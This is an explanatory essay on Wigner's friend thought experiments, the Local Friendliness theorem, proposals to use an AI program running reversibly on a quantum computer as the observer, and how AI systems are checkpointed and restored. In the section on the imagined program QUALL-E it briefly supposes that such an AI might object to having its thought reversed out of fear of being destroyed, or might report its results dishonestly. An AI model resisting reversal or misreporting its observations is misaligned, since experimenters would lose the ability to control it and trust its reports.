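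Many critics object that the chain combines records that never exist together. Each link is sound on its own. Ben's 1 shows that Anna got tails, and Ursula's "ok" shows that Ben saw 1. But Anna's prediction assumes that heads and tails stay distinct, and Ursula's measurement mixes them. After Ursula gets "ok", Ben's laboratory is in the state |1⟩, so Wigner is as likely to get "ok" as "fail". Anyone who then read Anna's memory would find heads or tails with equal probability, whatever she originally saw.

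Polychronakos turns this objection into new versions of Q and C, which apply only if nobody measures the people involved in a superposition of their memories before the predicted event. The contradiction then disappears, because Ursula measures Anna before Wigner gets his result, and Wigner's measurement disturbs Ben. Steane similarly argues that people who reason from an observation must allow for its later erasure. *How Quantum Mechanics can consistently describe the use of itself* points out that Q contains a hidden assumption that the friends' measurements cause no collapse.

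This answer to the contradiction is convincing, but it means that someone who follows the usual rules correctly can make a false prediction with no evidence of a mistake. It also leaves open whether Anna's original result is still a fact once its record is gone.

### The Local Friendliness theorem

In *Testing the reality of Wigner's friend's observations* (2019), Bong, Utreras-Alarcón and colleagues address that question with a theorem about observed results alone. According to *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026), Frauchiger and Renner ask how people can use quantum theory consistently, whereas this theorem requires only that quantum theory's predictions be correct and that an outsider be able to control an observer.

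A simple version needs one friend, Charlie, who measures a qubit from an entangled pair. Alice, outside his laboratory, has two settings. In setting 1, she asks Charlie for his result and adopts it as her own. In setting 2, she reverses his measurement, which erases his record, and then measures the qubit along a different direction. Bob, far away, measures the other qubit along one of two directions. Bong and colleagues make three assumptions, which they call "Local Friendliness" when taken together:

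- **Absoluteness of observed events**: a result that someone observes is a single fact for everyone. Charlie therefore has a result in every run, even if Alice erases it.
- **No superdeterminism**: freely chosen settings are not correlated with earlier events, such as Charlie's result.
- **Locality**: a choice of setting does not affect the probabilities of distant results.

Let D(x, y) be the probability that Alice's and Bob's results differ when she uses setting x and he uses setting y. The assumptions limit these probabilities:

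1. Suppose both use setting 2. If Charlie's result differs from Bob's, then either Charlie's differs from Alice's or Alice's differs from Bob's. The probability that Charlie and Bob differ is therefore at most the probability that Charlie and Alice differ, plus D(2, 2).
2. Bob's choice cannot affect how often Charlie and Alice differ. If Bob uses setting 1 instead, the same reasoning shows that they differ with a probability of at most D(2, 1) plus the probability that Charlie and Bob differ.
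3. Alice's choice cannot affect how often Charlie and Bob differ. In setting 1 her result is Charlie's, so these probabilities are D(1, 1) and D(1, 2).

Together, the steps give an inequality:

D(1, 2) ≤ D(1, 1) + D(2, 1) + D(2, 2)

The second and third steps apply locality to pairs of results. *Non-Absoluteness, Tracking, and Intersubjectivity in Perspectival Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026) stresses that the assumption has to cover the joint probabilities of such pairs, not just each result separately.

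Quantum theory predicts a violation because Alice's reversal restores the entanglement between the two qubits. For a suitable entangled pair, results along directions an angle θ apart differ with probability sin²(θ/2). If Charlie measures at 0°, Alice at 90° in setting 2, and Bob at 45° or 135°, the three probabilities on the right are about 0.15 each. D(1, 2) should then be at most 0.44, but quantum theory predicts 0.85.

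This inequality has the same form as a Bell inequality, but it follows from weaker assumptions. The derivation never assumes that distant results are independent, so it still holds under a common response to Bell's theorem, which keeps locality and free choice but allows one distant result to depend on the other. With three settings each, Local Friendliness also allows some correlations that violate Bell inequalities. Bong and colleagues use only results that someone observes. Brukner's earlier, similar theorem also gave truth values to statements about measurements that Wigner does not make, an assumption that critics could easily reject.

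Charlie's record and Alice's result in setting 2 never exist at the same time, as with Anna's coin and Ursula's "ok". Someone could therefore deny that Charlie's result is still a fact once Alice has erased it, but this means giving up absoluteness. This is hard to accept, because people normally think that what someone saw remains true even if every trace of it disappears.

### How the interpretations respond

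Each interpretation of quantum theory gives up something different:

| Interpretation | The friend's memory at two times | Frauchiger–Renner | Local Friendliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many worlds | No joint probability | Rejects S | Rejects absoluteness |
| Relational quantum mechanics | Not classified | Rejects C | Rejects absoluteness |
| QBism | The friend may use collapse | Rejects C | Rejects absoluteness |
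| Collapse theories | Collapse changes the probabilities | Rejects Q | Predicts no violation with real observers |
| Pilot waves | The joint probability is not linear | Rejects Q, if applied to the whole universe | Rejects locality |

In the many-worlds interpretation, both of the friend's results happen, each in its own branch of the world. Branches normally stay separate, so each version of her can trust her memory. Wigner's measurement recombines them. According to Allard Guérin and colleagues, the interpretation implies that her memory after the measurement has no unique past.

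In relational quantum mechanics, Wigner can compare the friend's result with his own only by interacting with her. Brukner objected that facts relative to one system can be ambiguous. The state (|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2 also correlates the two qubits' values of a second quantity, incompatible with the first, so it does not determine which quantity of one qubit has a value relative to the other. Di Biagio and Rovelli (2021), in *Relational Quantum Mechanics is about Facts, not States*, reply that the interaction determines which quantity acquires a value, and that the state alone does not reveal this. They distinguish relative facts from stable ones, whose relativity is negligible for most systems because of decoherence. Evans (2025), in *Is quantum mechanics merely a theory for us?*, sees the remaining issue as which interactions produce lasting records that different observers can compare.

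In QBism, a quantum state is one person's expectations about her own future experiences. Wigner and the friend have different expectations because they have had different experiences, and neither has to adopt the other's expectations. QBism also has a rule that people may not assign quantum states to themselves.

In Bohm's pilot-wave theory, the friend's memory is as definite as a pointer's position, but Wigner's measurement can change it. The theory's particles can also respond instantly to distant choices. Others have suggested giving up the assumption of free choice, but Bong and colleagues note that nobody has yet built a theory without it that reproduces all of quantum theory's predictions.

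Emily Adlam argues that giving up absolute results would undermine scientific practice, and with it the evidence for quantum theory. In her proposal, the friend's result stays definite, but the orientation of the friend's laboratory relative to Wigner's becomes indefinite. In *Adlam's Frame*, Di Biagio and de la Hamette (2026) object that the outsiders in Adlam's version record the particle's direction relative to their own laboratories, even in runs where they are supposed to record the friend's result. The experiment would then appear to violate the inequality without testing it.

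Giving up absolute results may have further consequences. *Questioning the absoluteness of free choices when internalized in Wigner's friend scenarios* (2026) uses similar locality assumptions to argue that a choice someone makes inside a sealed laboratory may not be an absolute fact either.

Collapse theories stay closest to the everyday picture. In them, superpositions of large objects physically collapse, so Wigner's test would give "yes" only half the time, and his reversal would fail. These predictions differ from those of standard quantum theory, so an experiment could in principle distinguish the two. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) describes conclusive tests with genuine observers as far out of reach.

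The friend's record would then be a lasting fact for everyone, but she still could not record her own complete state, because Breuer's theorem applies whether or not superpositions collapse. The arguments about Wigner's friend require her to record only one bit, which easily fits in her memory. They concern whether that bit is a fact for other people and whether it lasts, and neither depends on how much memory she has.

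Steane argues that a single-world account of quantum mechanics needs no new law of collapse if some records are permanent. For example, light that carries away a trace of the friend's result may travel so far that the expansion of the universe prevents it from ever returning. No one could then fully reverse the friend's measurement, even if the equations of motion are reversible.

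## Artificial intelligences in the role of Wigner's friend

A person constantly gives off heat, light and sound that carry traces of what they have just seen, so nobody knows how to reverse a human observation. A computer program might be a more practical friend. Its answers depend only on its logical state, so Wigner would not have to control every atom of a brain and body.

An ordinary computer can't serve as the friend, because its chips continually erase bits and release heat. A quantum computer's qubits are well isolated, and every step is reversible until someone reads the result. The program can still be ordinary. For example, the copying step of the three-bit machine is a standard operation on quantum computers. If a program made of such steps receives a qubit in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, it ends up in a superposition of having processed a 0 and having processed a 1.

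In the protocol of *Universal Quantum Computation in a Wigner's Friend Framework* (2026), the friend performs only simple, deterministic operations on classical messages, and Wigner reverses the friend's memory after each round. The friend's operations are too limited even for general classical computing, but Wigner's control of the laboratory lets him carry out any quantum computation on another system by repeating these rounds.

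### Deutsch's thinking machine

David Deutsch proposed an artificial friend in 1985, the year he introduced the universal quantum computer. Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel quote and discuss his plan in *A “thoughtful” Local Friendliness no-go theorem* (2022). Deutsch expected that machines would one day think as independently as people, and that one of them would agree to take part. Its designers would add a sense organ for measuring the qubit and store all the affected information in microscopic, thermally isolated parts. Deutsch also suggested using currents in superconductors, which many quantum computers now use.

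The idea that Wigner's friend can send a note without revealing her result comes from this proposal. In Deutsch's version, the friend is a machine that can still read its note after the reversal. The note is evidence that the machine once knew a single value, while Wigner's test shows that both values were present. Deutsch concluded that two copies of the machine had existed and then merged, as the many-worlds interpretation implies.

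Wiseman and colleagues doubt that the machine's note would be good evidence. The note must be identical in both branches, down to the last atom of ink, because any difference, even an extra comma, would ruin the experiment. They argue that the machine would therefore have to fix its message in advance, so the message would reveal nothing about its thoughts.

This goes slightly too far, because the machine can make the note depend on whether it has a result. Suppose two bits of its memory are 00 before the measurement, 01 after outcome 0, and 10 after outcome 1. A program that writes the note only when the bits differ will write it in both branches, but not if the measurement never happened. Wiseman and colleagues consider a similar check by an outside device and accept that it would be more convincing than an automatic message. But they point out that trusting the check means assuming that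 quantum theory correctly describes the machine, and someone who already assumes this has little need of the note.

The note also shows that, after a complete reversal, such a machine can keep a record of only those facts about its earlier state that were the same in both branches.

### A theorem about thoughts

The Local Friendliness theorem does not specify what counts as an observer, so anyone can dismiss an experiment by denying that its friend was one. Wiseman and colleagues therefore base a new version on thoughts, with four assumptions:

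- **Local Agency**: a freely chosen intervention, such as a measurement setting, is not correlated with relevant events outside its future light cone, the region that light from it could reach.
- **Physicalism**: every thought depends on a physical process in a brain or computer, and this process occupies a limited region of space and time.
- **Ego Absolutism**: "My communicable thoughts are absolutely real", and not just real relative to some person or world. Each reader is meant to apply this sentence to themselves.
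- **Friendliness**: if an independent party shows, in open-ended conversation, cognitive ability at least equal to mine, it has thoughts, and those it communicates are as real as mine.

Suppose an artificial intelligence passes the conversation test, observes a qubit and reports the result. Friendliness and Ego Absolutism together imply that its thought about the result is an absolute fact. Physicalism implies that the thought has a place and time, and Local Agency then implies that the thought cannot be correlated with settings that others choose too late or too far away to affect it. The Local Friendliness inequality follows as before.

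The test is possible if two technological assumptions hold: human-level artificial intelligence can run on a digital computer, and quantum computers can be made very large and fast. The theorem doesn't assume that quantum theory is universally true.

The new version has different consequences for collapse theories. Wiseman and colleagues argue that the rare, random collapses in the best-known theories would not stop a quantum computer, because error correction would repair them like any other fault. The program could then enter a superposition and violate the inequality. A defender of these theories would have to say that the program's thoughts were not real in the way a human's are, which means rejecting Friendliness.

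Kent (2023), in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, argues that the proof needs stronger assumptions. The current ones allow the number of thinking agents to differ between phases of the experiment, which Kent believes could happen even in single-world versions of quantum theory. Kent also thinks that human-level ability alone does not justify the assumptions and that the theorem should refer to consciousness. Wiseman and colleagues had avoided that word because thoughts seem easier to identify and less controversial.

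### The protocol

Wiseman and colleagues call their imagined program QUALL-E. It first talks with people until they accept it as an equal. During this stage, the quantum computer running it works like a classical one, with no large-scale entanglement.

QUALL-E then takes the place of Charlie, the friend in the Local Friendliness experiment. It observes its qubit, thinks about the result and sends Alice a message, but communicates nothing else. This takes about a second if it thinks at human speed. In setting 1, Alice reads the message. In setting 2, she returns it unread and runs the computer backwards for another second. QUALL-E then passes her the qubit to measure.

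QUALL-E's thoughts can be arbitrarily complicated. In one playful example, it has secretly decided that a 1 means someone loves it, so a 0 makes it sad. Alice must be able to tell from the message whether it saw 0 or 1, but she does not need to know what else it thought.

The reversal doesn't have to be perfect, since an earlier experiment with photons violated one of the inequalities despite about 20% noise. But Bob must be about a light-second away, nearly as far as the Moon, so that his choice cannot influence QUALL-E's thought.

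Wiseman and colleagues would also require QUALL-E's consent. It might object to losing a second of its life, or fear that the reversal would destroy it and create a new QUALL-E. The researchers suggest letting it withdraw during any run, and repeating the experiment with several willing programs in case one reports its results dishonestly.

### The size of the computer

The estimate starts from the assumption that human-level thought takes 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second.

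| Quantity for one second of thought | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic operations | 10¹⁵ |
| Logic gates, at 10,000 per operation | 10¹⁹ |
| Successive steps, if 10⁸ gates run at once | 10¹¹ |
| Logical qubits, at about three per gate | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Successive steps after moving data between qubits and building up complex gates | 10¹⁴ |
| Time per step | 189 microseconds |
| Total time | Almost 600 years |

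A logical qubit is one that error correction protects by spreading its state over many physical qubits, here roughly 1,000. So many logical qubits are needed because the simplest way to make a program reversible is to save an extra bit at every gate.

At this speed, no one could hold a conversation with QUALL-E during the reversible stage. Bob would also have to be hundreds of light-years away, because the required distance grows with the time a thought takes.

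Wiseman and colleagues suggest that better hardware and error correction might make each step 10,000 to a million times faster, and that a design that exploits the program's structure might speed up the computation by another factor of 1,000 to 10,000. At the upper end, these gains would bring QUALL-E to human speed. Only the part of its thinking that the observation affects has to be reversible, which could reduce the time further. But human-level thought might take a million times more operations than they assumed.

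### Experiments so far

In 2019 Massimiliano Proietti and colleagues used six photons to test an earlier inequality of Brukner's, and their results violated it by five standard deviations. Each friend was a photon that stored a record of another photon's polarisation. *Are Events Absolute?* (2025) describes such experiments as "analogue realizations" of Wigner's friend, since no conscious observer takes part.

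Bong and colleagues tested Local Friendliness itself in *A strong no-go theorem on the Wigner's friend paradox* (2019), which *Nature Physics* published in 2020. Their even simpler friend was the path of a photon. An optical device sent the photon along one of two paths according to its polarisation, so the path recorded the polarisation, and bringing the paths back together erased the record. They found that the results violated the inequalities, and suggested testing friends of increasing complexity, up to artificial intelligences on quantum computers.

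In *Towards violations of Local Friendliness with quantum computers*, Zeng, Labib and Russo (2024) began such a programme with friends made of several qubits. All of a friend's qubits become 0 if the measured qubit is 0, and 1 if it is 1. Zeng and colleagues rate each friend by its "branch factor", the difficulty of turning one branch into the other minus the difficulty of telling the two apart. With n qubits, swapping the branches requires flipping all n, but telling them apart requires checking only one, so the branch factor is n − 1.

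In their version of the inequality, any score above 0 is a violation, and quantum theory allows scores up to 0.83. IBM's Torino processor violated the inequality with friends of up to five qubits (branch factor 4), and Quantinuum's H1-1 did so with friends of up to 17 (branch factor 16). Two other IBM processors violated it only with a single-qubit friend. To rule out incorrectly prepared friends as the cause of a violation, Zeng and colleagues needed the correct state at least 93.66% of the time. They estimated how often the state was correct from the error rates of individual gates and did not measure it directly.

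A high branch factor does not make a system intelligent, however. The 17 qubits hold 17 copies of the same bit. By Zeng and colleagues' formula, ten qubits that are all 0 in one branch and in a random quantum state in the other would have a branch factor of more than 100,000, but they would be no more intelligent than the 17.

Laux and Cavalcanti (2026), in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, instead had the friend use its record. They ran each of four small agents ten times on IBM's Marrakesh processor, with 10,000 repetitions per run.

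| Agent | Behaviour | Two-qubit gates in setting 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex | Switches on a bit if it sees 1 | 5 | 0.465 |
| Guessing | Predicts a second result from the first | 7 | 0.435 |
| Fixed stake | Always bets 3/4 that the second result will be 1 | 7 | 0.378 |
| Betting | Chooses its stake according to the first result | 9 | 0.306 |

Between the two measurements, the circuit rotates the qubit so that the second result matches the first with probability 3/4. The guessing agent therefore always predicts that the first result will repeat, and on the real processor it was right 71.5% of the time. The betting agent stakes 1/4 on the second result being 1 if the first was 0, and 3/4 if the first was 1. The experimenters calculated these stakes beforehand and built them into the circuit.

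All four agents violated the inequality, but the scores fell as the agents became more complex. Hardware noise can explain this, since a more complex agent needs more gates. The experiment could not separate the effect of noise from any effect of the agent's complexity, which a test for new physics would have to do.

The tests on quantum processors also leave loopholes. In Laux and Cavalcanti's experiment, Alice's and Bob's qubits were on the same chip, but they would need to be about 1.8 kilometres apart to rule out signals between them. The chip also generated the measurement settings, which are supposed to be chosen freely. *Wigner's Friend as a Circuit* (2026) reports runs of a different Wigner's friend protocol, proposed by Maria Violaris, on IBM hardware.

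### What counts as an observer

If a photon's path counts as an observer, experiments have already refuted Local Friendliness, subject to these loopholes. In relational quantum mechanics, any physical system counts as an observer. Gonda and colleagues define their "subject" almost as broadly and leave aside how it uses what it learns.

Brukner (2021) argues against such broad definitions in *Qubits are not observers*, with a proof that two assumptions conflict. The first is that every correlation between an observer and a system counts as knowledge. The second is that states in which the observer knows different things are orthogonal, and so perfectly distinguishable.

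Let |+⟩ and |−⟩ stand for (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. The same entangled state of two qubits can then be written in two ways:

(|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2 = (|+⟩|+⟩ + |−⟩|−⟩)/√2

The first assumption implies that the second qubit knows the first is in |0⟩ when the second is in |0⟩, and knows the first is in |+⟩ when the second is in |+⟩. These are different pieces of knowledge, so the second assumption requires |0⟩ and |+⟩ to be orthogonal, but their overlap is about 0.71. Brukner concludes that an interaction is a measurement only if the observer's possible records are distinguishable and the observer can copy and communicate them.

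Di Biagio and Rovelli reply that the interaction determines which quantity acquires a value. This amounts to rejecting the first assumption. Brukner points out that a relationalist could instead reject the second, but would then need a very different idea of knowledge.

Brukner's argument rules out a single qubit as an observer but does not establish how much more an observer needs. Adding a third qubit that copies the record removes the ambiguity, because the state (|0⟩|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩|1⟩)/√2 cannot be written in any other way that gives each qubit orthogonal states in different terms. Laux and Cavalcanti's reflex agent makes such a copy, but few people would say that it thinks.

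In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) set a higher standard, under which an agent must build a model of the world, use it to compare possible actions, and reliably choose the best one. Someone deciding whether to walk or take the bus, for example, imagines both journeys, starting from the same information about the weather and the timetable. Comparing them requires copying that information, which the no-cloning theorem forbids if it consists of unknown quantum states. Swapping the states into the model does not help, because the environment would no longer be in the state the model describes. Adlam and colleagues argue that even with unlimited copies, the linearity of quantum theory would prevent the agent from reliably choosing the best action.

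Their result does not rule out QUALL-E. They accept that a quantum computer could simulate an agent if a classical source supplied its inputs as ordinary bits. QUALL-E's memories and knowledge would be in this form, so it could copy them freely. The qubit it observes is in an unknown quantum state, but QUALL-E needs to copy only the qubit's value, as an ordinary measurement does.

Givental (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Intelligent Qubits*. Givental replaces the people in the Wigner's friend and Frauchiger–Renner arguments with qubits that can reason, and traces the paradoxes to treating incompatible quantum quantities as if they all had definite values. Givental argues that a measurement has a result only when an irreversible memory stores it, so an observer cannot be part of an isolated quantum system, and QUALL-E would observe nothing while running reversibly.

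Bennett's work on computation poses a difficulty for this view because it shows that a program can go through the same logical steps on reversible and irreversible hardware. QUALL-E would therefore give the same answers on both. Someone who had accepted its thoughts as real during the conversation would have to say that those thoughts stopped being real when the computer stopped erasing bits. This position is consistent, but anyone who holds it must reject Friendliness and explain why thought should depend on erasure.

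### The obstacle in late 2026

Wiseman and colleagues suggested that QUALL-E might be a successor to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Today's models can hold long conversations on almost any subject, do days of skilled programming work and prove new theorems. Some people would still deny that they think, but the lack of a capable program is no longer the main obstacle. Laux and Cavalcanti write in a November 2026 paper that quantum computers "lag far behind".

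In 2025 IBM announced plans for a machine, due in 2029, that would have 200 logical qubits and could run 100 million gates. QUALL-E would need about 10¹⁷ times as many qubits and 10¹¹ times as many gates for each second of thought.

Progress in AI does little to close this gap, because a better model is not easier to run reversibly. Even GPT-3 would be far too large. It has 175 billion parameters and performs about 350 billion arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word it produces. At 10,000 gates per operation, that is 3.5 × 10¹⁵ gates, and the simplest reversible version would need about as many extra qubits. Simpler arithmetic and reusing qubits could reduce both numbers greatly, but each layer of the model works on 12,288 numbers at a time, and storing them at 16 bits each would take about 200,000 logical qubits.

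The parameters are less of a problem. They are the same whatever the model observes, so they could stay in an ordinary computer that controls which gates to apply. Everything that depends on the observation, including every word the model writes about it, has to stay in the quantum computer.

The model would also have to work without many things AI systems normally use. It could not search the web or run an outside program if its request depended on what it had seen, and nobody could keep a log of its reasoning. Even the length of its answer could reveal the result. If the model wrote 40 words after seeing 0 and 41 after seeing 1, an outside word counter would record the observation, and Alice could no longer reverse it.

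## Checkpoints: complete records of a digital system's state

An AI system on ordinary hardware does not have to run reversibly, so its operators can copy everything that determines how it will continue. This stored copy of the system's logical state is called a checkpoint, and the computation can resume from it. Companies that train large models save many checkpoints every day.

### What a checkpoint has to contain

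A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. To continue from the same point, it needs:

- its weights, the numbers that it learned in training
- its context, which is all the tokens it has read and written so far
- its cached activations, intermediate results for earlier tokens that it keeps to avoid recalculating them
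- the state of the random-number generator that helps to pick tokens
- its position in the program
- any messages in transit between the processors it runs on.

A checkpoint of a model in training also needs to include the model's place in the training data and the state of its optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights after each batch of text. Many optimisers keep a running total of recent adjustments to each weight, known as momentum. The weights alone are not the complete state, because two runs with the same weights but different momentum would have different weights after the next step.

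The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough detail in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) to estimate these sizes for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights that can process a million tokens at once.

| Component | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, when answering users | Mostly 4 bits each, plus scale factors | About 0.9 terabytes |
| Cached activations for a million tokens | 2% of 250 gigabytes | About 5 gigabytes |
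| Context of a million tokens | 17 bits each | About 2 megabytes |
| Random-number state and program position | A few numbers | Usually a few kilobytes at most |
| Weights, in training | 1.6 trillion × 4 bytes | 6.4 terabytes |
| Momentum, in training | 1.6 trillion × 4 bytes | 6.4 terabytes |

The 250-gigabyte figure assumes a common design in a model with 61 layers, at 4,096 bytes per token in each layer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs far less because it compresses every 4 or 128 tokens into one entry. The momentum figure assumes 4 bytes per number and would halve at 2 bytes.

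The amount of message data in transit depends on when the checkpoint is taken. Sending one token's data to one of the model's specialised sub-networks and getting the result back takes about 21.5 kilobytes. Between training steps, no such messages need to be in transit.

A training checkpoint therefore takes about 12.8 terabytes, or 10¹⁴ bits. Recording the microstate of a kilogram of silicon would take 7 × 10²⁵ bits.

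### Copying a system that keeps changing

The simplest way to get a consistent copy is to pause the system, as a computer does when it hibernates. Training a language model includes a convenient time to make the copy. Each training step runs the model on a batch of text, computes how each weight contributed to the errors, and then changes the weights. According to *Checkmate* (2025), existing systems copy the weights and optimiser state out of the processors' memory during the first two stages, when neither changes. They then write the copy to storage while training continues.

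Another method is copy-on-write, in which the snapshot and the running program share the same memory at first. When the program is about to change a block of memory, the operating system gives it a separate copy of that block, so the snapshot keeps the old contents.

Unix and related operating systems, including Linux, use this method to let a program copy itself. Suppose process 500 has a counter in its memory set to 7, and it calls a function named fork. The operating system creates a second process, number 501, with the same memory contents, including the counter at 7. Both processes continue from the instruction after the call, but the call returns 501 in the original process (the parent) and 0 in the copy (the child).

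The program can use this value to give the two processes different jobs. For example, the child can write its memory to disk while the parent goes on counting to 8 and 9. The database program Redis saves its data this way. If the call returned the same value in both processes, they would do the same thing next, because nothing else in their memory would show which was the copy. The operating system, which is outside both processes, has to supply the difference.

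The copy also needs memory beyond what the original uses. If a program occupies 10 gigabytes and changes 2 gigabytes while the child is saving, the two processes together need 12. If the program changes everything, they need 20. The child also lacks some of the state that affects the parent. A program can run several threads, or sequences of instructions, at the same time, but fork copies only the thread that called it, and it does not copy data held on a graphics processor.

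### A snapshot of many machines

Pausing is harder when a system consists of many machines with no common clock. Suppose machine P holds 100 credits and machine Q holds 50. If someone records P's balance before P sends 30 credits to Q, and Q's balance after the credits arrive, the recorded balances add up to 180 credits, though the system only ever had 150.

Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), solved this problem without stopping the machines. A machine that records its own state immediately sends a marker to each machine it can send messages to, ahead of any further messages. What a machine does when a marker arrives depends on whether it has already recorded its state:

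- If it has not, it does so at once and records the channel that brought the marker as empty.
- If it has, it records as "in transit" every message that arrived on that channel after it recorded its state and before the marker.

The following example has the same order of events as one of theirs, but with credits in place of abstract states.

| Event | P holds | Q holds | On the way to Q | On the way to P |
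|---|---|---|---|---|
| P records its 100 credits and sends Q a marker | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| P sends 30 credits to Q | 70 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| Q sends 20 credits to P | 70 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| P receives the 20 credits and records them as in transit | 90 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Q receives the marker, records its 30 credits and sends P a marker | 90 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| P receives Q's marker and finishes recording | 90 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

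The snapshot shows 100 credits at P, 30 at Q and 20 on the way to P, which adds up to 150. It leaves out the 30 credits on the way to Q because P sent them after recording its balance. Anyone who restarts the system from this snapshot has to deliver the 20 credits to P again, or they will be lost.

The system was never in the recorded state, since P no longer held 100 credits by the time Q held 30. But it would have been in that state if Q had sent its credits before P did. Chandy and Lamport prove that, in general, the system could have gone from its state at the start of the recording to the recorded state, and from there to its state at the end. A snapshot can therefore be a sound place to restart from even if the system was never in the state it records.

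The snapshot can also reveal conditions that persist once they begin, such as every machine being stuck waiting for another. If the snapshot shows the machines stuck, they are still stuck when the recording ends, and if it doesn't, they were not stuck when the recording began.

The algorithm assumes that channels lose no messages and deliver them in the order sent. The recorded state excludes the markers and the stored records, so the machines do not have to record the recording process itself.

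### Checkpoints in large training runs

Training usually doesn't need this algorithm, because all the processors finish one update of the weights before any starts the next. But it does need frequent checkpoints, because one broken part can stop the whole run. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 processors, it had 419 failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

MLCommons, an industry group that publishes benchmarks, estimates that a checkpoint takes up 105 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights and 15 terabytes for one with a trillion. Optimiser state accounts for 13.2 of those 15 terabytes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs less storage per weight, partly because its main optimiser keeps one running number for each weight, while the more common Adam optimiser keeps two.

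The best evidence on how often companies save checkpoints is Lockwood's *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training* (2025), which covers 85,000 checkpoints from 40 production runs, each on more than 1,024 processors. One run, for a model with about 800 billion weights, saved a checkpoint every 40 minutes, and each typically took 3.6 minutes to write. In almost every run, checkpoints were being written less than 10% of the time, and training continued during the writes. Lockwood, who works for the storage company VAST Data, estimated the models' sizes from the sizes of their checkpoints.

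These figures cover only checkpoints that reached shared storage. Lockwood infers that companies also save more often to drives inside the training machines, which usually survive a failure. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives 30 minutes or 100 training steps as typical intervals for checkpoints in remote storage. The system it describes can save after every step and slows training by less than 0.9%. In a three-month run on 9,600 processors, up to 97% of the time went on productive training.

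Larger clusters fail more often, so they need more frequent checkpoints. MLCommons uses a model of failure rates to calculate that a cluster of 100,000 processors should save a checkpoint every 1.5 minutes and take no more than 4.4 seconds each time. The runs that Lockwood observed sent checkpoints to shared storage much less often.

### Why checkpoints are consistent with the limits

Checkpoints do not violate Breuer's theorem, because they are stored outside the system whose state they record. If the disk counts as part of the system, the checkpoint is incomplete because it does not describe everything on the disk. The storage can be in the same building or the same machine, as long as the recorded state does not include it. Wan and colleagues, for example, back up each group of machines on machines in other groups. The cluster as a whole therefore contains a complete record of its own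 training state, but that state does not include the memory that holds the backups.

A checkpoint also describes a past moment, so it remains correct after the optimiser next changes the weights.

The no-cloning theorem does not apply either, because a checkpoint records only ordinary bits and leaves out the microstate of the chips.

An operator can use a checkpoint to predict what the original system will do by running a copy ahead of it with the same inputs. This stops working if the original receives the prediction, as Ismael's box of coloured lights does, because the copy ran without that input.

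### Does a restored system continue in the same way?

A checkpoint is complete if the restored system continues exactly as the original would have, given the same inputs. ByteDance's engineers sometimes test this after changing their code. They go back several steps, repeat them, and check that the model's measured error matches the earlier values to the last bit.

The test often fails for models that answer users. The temperature setting controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so the same model with the same context should always write the same text.

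In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a study of why this does not happen. The company gave Qwen3-235B, a model whose weights are public, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City".

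The differences begin with rounding. A computer stores most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. For example, 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1, but (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the computer rounds 0.1 + 10²⁰ to 10²⁰.

A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in the results can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may change too. Many engineers blamed these differences on the order in which a chip's parallel parts finish, but Thinking Machines found that this was not the main cause, since repeating the same multiplication 1,000 times gave identical results.

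Thinking Machines replaced the routines responsible with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the new routines took 55 seconds for a job that normally took 26, and an improved version took 42.

A copy of the weights, the context and the random-number state would miss the load from other users, which was also part of the original server's state. Operators can record the load too or make sure that it has no effect. Even then, an exact continuation can depend on the type of chip and the version of the software, because different ones may round differently.

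DeepSeek uses routines of this kind for both training and answering. These routines also make some of the saved state redundant, because the system can rebuild the model's cached activations exactly from its weights and the tokens. DeepSeek's system for generating text during training adds each new token to a log as soon as the model produces it. If another job needs the processors, the system saves the cache as well. If a hardware failure destroys the cache, the system rebuilds it from the log.

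*DeepSeek-V4* explains that restarting interrupted answers from the beginning would teach the model to write shorter answers. Long answers are more likely to be interrupted, so restarting them with new random choices would make short answers too common among those that finish.

### What stays outside the checkpoint

Many AI systems now work as agents, using tools such as programs, databases and email. Restoring only part of such a system can leave it inconsistent. *DeltaBox* (2026) gives the example of an agent's files and its running programs. Restoring only the files may leave a program with the contents of a file that no longer exists in its memory, while restoring only the programs may leave them relying on files that have since changed.

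Operators can save the state of files and programs together, but often cannot save the state of a service someone else owns. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report on its changes. Restoring the agent's computer to a checkpoint from before this work removes the report but leaves the changes in the database.

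Their system records how to reverse each change it supports. For instance, it saves the old values in a database row before the agent overwrites them. Keeping these records added 1% to 3% to the time agents took on administration tasks. But the system can reverse an action on a remote service only if the service offers a way to undo it, and it can't reverse the effect of an email that someone has already read.

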